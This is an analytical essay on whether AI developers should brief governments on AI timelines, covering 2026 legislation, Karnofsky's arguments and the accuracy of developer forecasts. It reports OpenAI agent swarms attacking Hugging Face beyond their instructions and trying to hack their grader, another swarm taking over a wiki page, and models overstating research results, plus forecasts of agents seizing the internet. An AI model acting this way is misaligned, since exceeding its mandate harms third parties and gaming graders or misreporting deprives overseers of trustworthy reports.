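In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for ways to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

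Amodei followed with an essay on 12 September, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei also warned that a swarm might seize the internet within six to 12 months. The essay's proposals were outside evaluators inside every frontier company, a common limit on the pace of development among companies in democracies and, as far as possible, an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman publicly agreed that development should slow.

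The warning combined a forecast with something that had already happened, and officials responded to different parts of it. Trump dismissed all of it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and that the administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of safety rules in three days. Trump's posts were about who was winning and who was in charge, and did not dispute Amodei's timing.

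House members have responded to the forecasts in different ways, as Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, saw "a false sense of urgency" and, like Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, pointed out that AI executives could slow down without the government's help. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex to legislate on before the end of the year. Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House task force on AI, wanted Congress to act soon because of recent "warning shots", and feared "a Chernobyl moment". Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, promoted a bill on "rogue" agents that would have a federal agency set standards for identifying, monitoring and cutting off AI agents on a network.

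The House members who wanted action argued from incidents, and the one who discussed how soon the danger might come did so to play it down. Senator Schiff, a Democrat, drew on both warnings and incidents. Writing the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Schiff urged Congress to heed the message from "AI experts and industry executives" and cited developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". Schiff singled out independent monitors inside AI companies, the first step in Amodei's plan, as one of the most promising suggestions. Of all the replies, Schiff's is the best evidence that a developer's warning influenced a lawmaker.

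Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections. It called for five elements in a federal law. Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, thought the next Congress might take up the proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that they had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

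### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The publication Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four co-sponsors from both parties. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports Obernolte's stated reasons, which were that AI "is advancing rapidly", with no date given, and that Americans needed protection from catastrophic risk.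 The July attack may have helped the bill but probably did not inspire it, because the bill grew out of an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised it, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. His September article explains most fully why he wants to legislate, based on both executives' warnings and the agents' behaviour.

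The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Past incidents alone would hardly justify such limits. They make sense only if one expects much more powerful systems, so this part of the draft depends on a forecast, whoever made it.

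### Did demonstrations matter more than forecasts?

Several observers attribute the change in Washington to AI's demonstrated abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dated a "remarkable shift" in AI policy to the Mythos announcement in April, and saw it most clearly among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed national security concerns for months. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also credited recent gains in model capabilities for the renewed attention to AI's risks. Amodei gave much the same account, but is hardly a neutral source, having written in support of new laws while heading the company that built Mythos.

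The order of events suggests that officials respond more to demonstrations and incidents than to forecasts. They had heard forecasts of powerful AI arriving in 2026 or 2027 since Amodei's essay of October 2024, but for a year and a half they did little beyond creating the Pentagon committee. Trump's executive order came two months after Mythos. On 23 July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Demonstrations are also easier to check, because government testers can try out a model's hacking skills themselves but could not have tested a prediction about 2027 in 2025.

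Voters also turned against data centres in 2026 and were worried about jobs, which made AI a liability for the administration in an election year, Associated Press reported. Demonstrations did not persuade everyone, since Trump called for no new safeguards even after Mythos and the July attack. According to Scribner, the administration did delay the release of Mythos, but it had been feuding with Anthropic and may have had more than one reason.

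The forecasts may also have influenced how officials interpreted the demonstrations. Schiff had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies before the agents misbehaved, and he took the incidents as "harbingers" of worse. Downing heard about the same incidents and thought the alarm was misplaced. Lawmakers' existing expectations of AI seem to have affected how seriously they took a small, harmless failure, although two politicians from opposing parties are weak evidence.

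Demonstrations also tend to produce rules about whatever has just gone wrong. The Lawler and Gottheimer bill would help an organisation find and cut off a rogue agent on its network, but it would do little to prepare the country for AI that can replace most office workers. Waiting for a demonstration also leaves a government less time to prepare. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, they would have begun around June 2028, at the end of the period in which Amodei thought powerful AI likely. For them to start by mid-2027, Congress would have had to pass them by the end of 2025, about four months before anyone outside Anthropic could cite Mythos.

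## Why do some plans tell developers to warn officials, and others advise against it?

The main reason to warn officials about transformative AI is to give the government more time to prepare, which only works if developers can see further ahead than officials. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, advised AI companies in 2023 not to seek more attention from governments because he feared that governments would act too early and then be stuck with the result. Three years later, when he was working at Anthropic, he agreed with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

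### Plans that favour warning

In *What AI companies should do* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman listed steps that a responsible developer should take even if its rivals do not. These include informing policymakers about what AI can do and, once there is better evidence of it, the risk that AI systems will work against the people in charge of them. The developer should also describe the worst plausible outcome from AI and say how likely it thinks that outcome is.

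Stein-Perlman's most specific reason for involving the government concerns the years after AGI, defined in the post as AI that can make top human scientists obsolete. Stein-Perlman assumes that developers would need another 5 to 10 years to build AI trustworthy enough to be left in charge of important decisions. Rivals might not wait that long, and no company could stop them by itself. The plan therefore calls for the developer to inform the US government and persuade it to stop anyone from building "wildly superintelligent" AI in the meantime.

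The post does not say how early that conversation should start. If a developer waits until it has AGI, the government will have to design and enforce a ban while other companies are catching up. Stein-Perlman thought that AI able to speed up research massively might appear as early as 2027, and told companies to plan their security around that date. The list does not include sharing such a date with officials.

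Bowman's *The Checklist* has the same gap, with no item on disclosing timelines. Its goals include well-calibrated forecasts of when dangerous abilities will emerge and when safeguards will be ready, but Bowman wanted these mainly for Anthropic's own planning, such as deciding how much safety margin its tests need. Another goal is to build simple, rigorous demonstrations of a risk once it starts to appear in real models, so that policymakers and other non-specialists can see it. Yet Bowman thought transformative AI would probably arrive this decade if it was possible at all, and wanted institutions with democratic legitimacy to make the biggest decisions after that, which means they would need to know roughly when to be ready.

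An earlier plan did include a duty to warn, but only about present danger. In 2023 Karnofsky worked on "responsible scaling policies" with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In such a policy, a company says what safeguards it needs before it builds AI with certain abilities. METR proposed that a company might sometimes continue despite unacceptable risks because its rivals would not stop. It should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

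Karnofsky now thinks this plan relied on a clear line between safe and dangerous that does not exist. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that waits for proof of danger before warning anyone could wait a long time, which is a good reason to give officials probabilities earlier.

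Marsh addressed the US government instead of the companies, in a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The post names two priorities, awareness within government and preparation for international agreements, and sorts the possible futures into four plans:

- Plan A: the United States, China and others agree to slow AI down, and check that everyone complies.
- Plan B: the US government is fully engaged but has no such agreement. It builds up a lead over other countries and then spends the lead on safety research.
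- Plan C: companies lead the race with little government involvement, and those at the front are worried enough to spend some of their lead on safety.
- Plan D: companies race, and the leader is not concerned about safety.

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest and Plan B the next best, but thinks Plans C and D are the most likely. Plans A and B both require the government to understand what is coming. Marsh adds that some useful policies take a long time to prepare, and that much of the work towards AGI already happens in secret, so a government that doesn't arrange oversight soon may lose track of the most advanced systems.

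A developer may need to involve the government early to protect its models from foreign spies. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a "reasonable probability" that within two years its models would be capable enough to need protection from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause in development or a comparable slowdown. He also quoted a RAND report saying that the highest level of security will probably require help from the national security community. Government agencies would need time to provide that help.

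Anthropic also favours giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, according to a June 2026 company report quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The Decoder describes this as a case for a verifiable pause. Governments would have to work out how to check one another's compliance before using that option.

### What a year's delay costs

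Suppose a policy takes 18 months to start working, and a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that transformative AI will arrive within 18 months and a 45% chance that it will arrive within 30. (These numbers are invented.) If the government starts now, there is a 25% chance that the policy will be late. If it starts a year later, the policy won't be ready until month 30, which raises that chance by 20 percentage points, to 45%.

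The developer's forecast only matters if it changes what the government does. Suppose officials who had not heard it would put the two chances at 5% and 10%:

| Government starts | Policy ready | Chance it is late, by the developer's forecast | Chance it is late, by the officials' own guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | Month 18 | 25% | 5% |
| A year later | Month 30 | 45% | 10% |

Suppose also that starting now costs an extra $1 billion, because officials know less and will have to redo some of the work, and that being late costs $10 billion. By the developer's forecast, waiting a year adds an expected loss of $2 billion (20% of $10 billion) and saves $1 billion, so the government should start now. By the officials' own guess, waiting adds an expected loss of only $0.5 billion (5% of $10 billion), so the briefing would change their decision from waiting to starting now.

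If being late cost $50 billion, the government should start now under either forecast, and if being late cost $2 billion, the government should wait under either. A timeline briefing is most useful for policies in between, where the decision depends on how soon the AI is likely to come.

The example also shows the limits of a warning. Even a government that acts on the day of the briefing has a 25% chance of being late. If the briefing has only a 10% chance of persuading officials to start now, it lowers the chance of being late only from 45% to 43%. Even that small reduction would be worthwhile if briefings did no harm, but Karnofsky thought that drawing governments' attention to AI could do a good deal of harm.

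### Karnofsky's objection

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that AI companies generally should not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though he thought forming relationships with policymakers could be good.

Part of Karnofsky's concern was that hype about AI draws in money and careless companies, which leaves less time to prepare. Some people argued that hype at least helps society understand what is coming, but he thought it gave a skewed picture. In his view, the main risks are hard to understand, while it is easy to conclude that AI is powerful and that people like oneself should be the ones to build it. He also thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, which he believed made hype more dangerous because safety research, security and standards had barely begun.

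He explained his doubts about governments in a follow-up of 24 February 2023, *How major governments can help with the most important century*. The Cold Takes post gives four reasons:

- Nobody knows much about what the most important situations will look like. He therefore preferred steps that have limited downsides and would be useful in many possible futures.
- Governments are "stickier" than companies. They find it much harder to get rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense, so they should keep their options open.
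- Governments think too much about building powerful AI before other countries do, and too little about dangers that everyone shares.
- The results are hard to predict. Promoting action on AI raises its profile relative to other issues, and even a very influential person will find it harder to foresee what a government will do than what a company will do.

Karnofsky did want governments to hire and educate people who take the highest-stakes risks seriously, gather intelligence on how advanced AI is in other countries, fund research on keeping AI under control, and build relationships with leading AI researchers. But governments are unlikely to do these things unless they are paying attention to AI, and they would do them better if they knew what developers expected. The objection is therefore more persuasive against publicity campaigns than against a private briefing from a company that officials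 already know.

Sticky policies strengthen the case for waiting, as the lead-time example can show. Suppose starting early costs $3 billion instead of $1 billion because the government writes a bad rule and can't repeal it. Waiting is then better even by the developer's forecast, since it saves $3 billion and adds only $2 billion in expected losses. But governments can make policies less sticky by giving them an end date. Congress did so with the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, which closes at the end of 2027, and Marsh suggested a two-year limit for a joint committee of Congress on AGI. Officials can also start with measures that are useful in most futures, such as learning how to test models.

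Karnofsky's last reason is harder to answer, because nobody can be sure what a government will do with a warning. Marsh concedes that bringing more AI expertise into the US government could make bad regulation more likely or help the executive branch take control of the industry. Marsh considers this a minor drawback, partly because American institutions make a coup difficult, and partly because much of the risk of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. Reasonable people could disagree with that judgement.

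The situation has also changed since 2023, when Karnofsky was advising companies on whether to draw governments' attention to AI. By early 2025, the White House was already writing a national AI plan and had asked the public for ideas. If developers had kept quiet about their timelines, officials would still have made AI policy, but with less idea of how soon they might need it. This is the best reply to the objection, though it doesn't remove the risk that a warning would encourage a race.

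Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in the question through his wife, who worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI and owned shares in both. Companies that attract less attention from governments may face fewer rules, so his advice could have benefited them. But he also advised them to avoid flashy demonstrations, which help AI companies raise money and recruit staff.

### Has Karnofsky changed his mind?

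Karnofsky now puts much more emphasis on government. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said he saw no way to reduce AI risk to a low level unless government policy played an important part. He hoped that people trying to alarm the public into supporting strict international rules would succeed. He also named informing the world as one of three ways a leading AI company can reduce risk, since it can see how its models behave in tests and in use.

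He still doubted that more warnings would achieve much. "A lot of people have said a lot of stuff," he told the interviewer. He thought any dramatic change in political will would most likely come from new evidence or from an incident that made the risk more concrete. Washington's response to Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 supports this view.

In a February 2026 post, Karnofsky explained why Anthropic had rewritten its responsible scaling policy, a change he led. The company no longer implied that it would pause on its own if it could not keep the risks low. Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude, correctly in his view, that Anthropic could not keep risks low without their help. But he did not want the company to commit to pausing as a way of raising the alarm, because he expected that, while the evidence was unclear, people would see a pause by one company as "crying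 wolf".

Someone can believe both that governments must eventually regulate AI and that companies were right not to seek their attention in 2023, so none of this retracts the 2023 advice. However, that advice is hard to combine with the view that governments are essential, unless one expects governments to learn what they need to know from other sources.

Some readers thought Karnofsky was treating public opinion as something companies could not change. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that frontier developers have a responsibility to create the political will for a pause by telling the public that one is possible and desirable. Another regretted that the line about not leaving AI to the companies was a single sentence two-thirds of the way through a long post. A defender of the policy replied that Anthropic was already helping by publishing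 the risks of its models and inviting outside review.

The same discussion revisited an argument from about 2023. Some AI safety workers had wanted to tell policymakers right away that progress was too fast. Others thought it was too early, and most of the field's effort went into tests that would show when AI became dangerous and promises about what companies would do then. One commenter put the share at about 60% of the field's talent and money, though another thought this was too high. Karnofsky replied that political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of his hopes, but he thought this was even worse news for those who had wanted an immediate pause. Low political will doesn't settle the argument, because it could mean that companies warned officials too little or that warnings don't work.

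By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was openly seeking the government's attention. Amodei released his June essay on AI policy with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework for people who lose their jobs to AI. He promised "substantial financial backing" for both the proposal and the framework.

### Do developers know more than officials?

Developers know more than officials about their unreleased models and how much those models speed up the developers' own research, both of which matter for timelines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argued that public benchmarks show a lot about what AI can do but cannot show how much it is speeding up AI development. Measuring that speedup takes evidence from inside the companies. Some public tests are also becoming too easy. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's test of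 long tasks, close to the most the test could measure without new tasks.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 17 September that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. An official who had seen only Anthropic's products could not have worked out either number. But the estimate relies on the company's own models to rate who led each piece of work, and "led" does not mean that Claude worked alone, because people supervised it.

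The figure is also weaker evidence about speed than it seems. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work would take people, and that Claude finishes its part instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. The work would then take 74% as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work to double the speed this way. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would make the speedup larger, and takes time to do its own share, which would make it smaller.

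In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

Even with the same internal data, experts can disagree about what it means. Anthropic asked its staff how much more they got done with AI, and the median answer was four times as much, according to The Decoder, though the company thought the true figure was lower. It also estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it observed before overall progress doubled. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at that AI safety group disagreed with both figures:

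| Who | How much faster staff would have to work for AI progress to double |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | About 40 times, if they now work four times as fast |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |

If Redwood's estimate is right and the staff do work four times as fast, Anthropic is already close to doubling its rate of progress. The Redwood researcher thought it more likely that the survey had overstated the gain, and wrote that better measurements would be difficult but possible. An official who heard only "four times as productive" could draw almost any conclusion about timelines. Outsiders may be just as good as developers at working out what the developers' data implies.

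A company may also have reasons not to report what it knows. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high level of danger would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how this gave the company an incentive not to make that declaration, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky, a company insider, confirmed that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Governments could create the same problem if they heavily penalised candid forecasts.

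Officials have some advantages over developers. Intelligence agencies may know more than any American company about AI projects in China. A government can also ask every developer the same question, whereas Anthropic cannot see OpenAI's unreleased models. Government economists may also be better at judging how fast businesses will adopt a new system.

Outside evaluators can now see some evidence that only developers used to see. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic in October 2026, and a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's risk reports now cover models it uses only internally, and the company is moving towards outside review of them, which Karnofsky called "quite experimental". An organisation that does not sell AI models can therefore give officials a second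 opinion on some of a developer's most important evidence.

However, METR's assessment covers only one company, and an official who wants to know how fast the whole industry is moving would need comparable figures from the others. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is still a discussion draft. Until a law like it passes, what the US government can learn about unreleased models will depend largely on what each developer agrees to show it.

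## How accurate have developers' forecasts been?

The deadlines for two prominent forecasts by AI developers had passed by December 2026. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong, though it came true at Anthropic within the following year. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it met its goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026. The final dates for powerful AI and AGI have not yet passed, and Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped.

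### Scoring a forecast

People who study forecasting often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. If an event does not happen, a company that gave it a 30% chance scores 0.09 and a company that gave it 90% scores 0.81. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better to answer 50% to everything.

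A bad score on one forecast is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since even a good forecaster's 90% predictions will be wrong one time in ten. An average score over dozens of forecasts is more informative, but developers have attached probabilities to very few of theirs.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for Anthropic's statement that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, because it includes no probability and no date after which it would be wrong. Sam Altman's "confident" forecast of AGI before January 2029 has a deadline but no probability. A miss would score 0.56 if he meant 75% and 0.90 if he meant 95%.

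In March 2025, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei expected powerful AI in two, three or "maybe four" years, meaning models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". Read as a 75% chance by March 2029, this forecast will get a Brier score of 0.06 if the AI arrives by then and 0.56 if it does not. Anthropic's submission to the White House the same month gave an earlier date and no probability.

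### The record so far

| Made | Forecast | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI as early as 2026, perhaps much later | Not clearly here; no score possible |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed; true at Anthropic by September 2026 |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code in 12 months | No score possible |
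| March 2025 | Amodei: Anthropic's models may, in 2025, be able to give unskilled people expert help with weapons such as biological ones | Unclear; in May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule it out, and added safeguards |
| March 2025 | Amodei: Nobel-level AI in two to four years, 70–80% confidence | Open until March 2029 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and before January 2029 | Open |
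| March 2025 | Anthropic's website: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open for about four more months |
| May 2025 | Altman: AI may unlock a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 by designing experiments | Breakthroughs came, but the most famous were in mathematics; no score possible |
| May 2025 | Altman: AGI before January 2029 | Open |
| October 2025 | Altman: an AI research intern is plausible by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
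| October 2025 | Altman: an AI researcher is plausible by March 2028 | Open |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic: at least a 60% chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Open |
| June 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Open until mid-2028 |
| September 2026 | Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over the internet in six to 12 months | Open until September 2027 |
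| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: AGI in two to three years | Open until October 2029 |

### The share of code written by AI

Amodei made the 90% forecast in answer to a question about jobs across the economy, so most listeners would have taken him to mean code everywhere. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* acknowledged that this share is very hard to measure, but concluded after six months that the forecast had not come true. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, whether the forecast had come true, and Claude gave it an F.

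The forecast also failed even if Amodei meant only code at Anthropic. About seven months after he made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared code base. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate is rough because it relied partly on private conversations with employees. Amodei had said in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly".

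The Redwood author inferred from the phrase "three to six months" that Amodei gave the forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a flat 50%. The author had expected the forecast to fail, and guessed that their own full set of probabilities would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", which means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. The author had not written those probabilities down beforehand, so the comparison is hypothetical.

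Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and 15 months after the forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI now wrote all their code, but individual engineers may not be typical of their companies. Anthropic provided better evidence that autumn, when it gave a company-wide figure in its securities filing. In October, the French trade publication LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the 90% figure from the filing. The amended version put Claude's share of contributions at over 90% in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic therefore passed 90% between October 2025 and September 2026, at most a year after Amodei's deadline.

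An official who had heard the forecast in 2025 could still have misjudged what it meant for timelines. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet an outside group found that Anthropic was developing AI only about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The different baseline years could hardly explain most of the gap between code output and progress.

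### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced the intern goal in a livestream in October 2025. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes him as calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both, which sounds much more certain than "plausible".

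OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set the goal itself and also judged whether it had been met, using, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, its own metrics.

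Its data do fit the description of an intern. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks, as judged by another AI system, generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work, which suggests that the 2028 goal of an AI researcher is much harder.

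Meeting this goal is some evidence that OpenAI can predict its own research progress about a year ahead. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict AGI, because a company can improve its chances of meeting an internal goal by spending more on it or defining success generously.

### Has the date for powerful AI moved?

If a forecaster says "two years away" every year, readers can't see the error from any single forecast. Converting each forecast to a calendar date shows whether the predicted date keeps moving.

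Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI moved later by up to a year over 15 months. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, which puts the earliest date at January 2027. That is roughly the latest date Anthropic gave on its website in March 2025.

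Amodei's central expectation has held up better. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he gave a range from March 2027 to March 2029, with a midpoint of March 2028. In June 2026, he thought powerful AI was likely between mid-2027 and mid-2028 if scaling laws held, which puts the midpoint about three months earlier. The comparison is loose because the 2025 forecast did not have that condition, but the two forecasts don't show him steadily moving the date later. Axios quoted a firmer version from January, in which Amodei wrote that if progress continued, it could not be "more than a few years" before AI was better than people at essentially everything.

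Between April and October 2026, the far end of Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved from April 2031 to October 2029. In April he called AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

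According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis based his AGI forecast partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. That progress is weak evidence for when AGI will arrive, because Isomorphic's software is built for biology and a drug can enter a trial without any AI being close to human-level general intelligence.

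None of Anthropic's forecast periods for the arrival of powerful AI has ended. The one on its website ends in early 2027, and the one in its submission ends at the end of 2027.

Powerful AI will probably not arrive within the period given on the website. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Training a frontier model usually takes months, so if powerful AI does arrive in that period, it would almost have to be a model that Anthropic or a rival has already trained.

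Developers' forecasts are also harder to score because developers control some of what they predict. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 because companies agreed to slow down, forecasts of an earlier date will get worse Brier scores, even though they may have been right about what was possible. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving one probability that powerful AI will arrive by a given date if development continues at full speed, and another if it slows down.

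### Testing the four properties of powerful AI

Anthropic's March 2025 definition requires four properties at once. AI had some of them by December 2026, but the public evidence does not show that it had all four.

The standard for intellectual ability is that of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines. Three of the four disciplines Anthropic named (computer science, mathematics and engineering) have no Nobel Prize, so it is unclear whom the AI should be compared with in those fields.

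In mathematics, AI has met any reasonable version of this standard. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The first version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

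On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Whether VP equals VNP had been an open question since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

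AI also does well in physics when someone has already framed the problem. *TheoPhysEval*, published by Chandra and colleagues in October 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer to 49, for under $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The graders first marked some correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

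The results are much weaker when the AI has to invent a method or judge which idea is worth pursuing:

- In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.
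- In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.
- In *TASTE*, from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

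These are small studies. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will typically score within about five percentage points of 50%, so the best model's 60% is not far above chance, and the apparent decline in newer models could be luck. The gap between the models and the human score is harder to attribute to luck. Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and Epoch AI's cleanest result comes from models that were no longer the best by December.

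The pattern still makes sense. A mathematician who asks for a proof has already chosen the question, and a computer can check the answer. A scientist often has to find the question first and may wait years to learn whether it was a good one. Nobel Prize winners have done both, so the evidence supports the claim in mathematics but not yet in "most disciplines".

**Computer use.** AI is close to being able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July operated across other people's computer systems without being told to, and Fortune reported that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. These alarming incidents show that agents can act on the open internet, but not that AI can handle every interface, especially live audio and video.

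The verdict also depends on the definition. The submission required only that the AI be able to do all this, whereas Amodei's version requires it to do so with more skill than the most capable people in the world, which is unproven.

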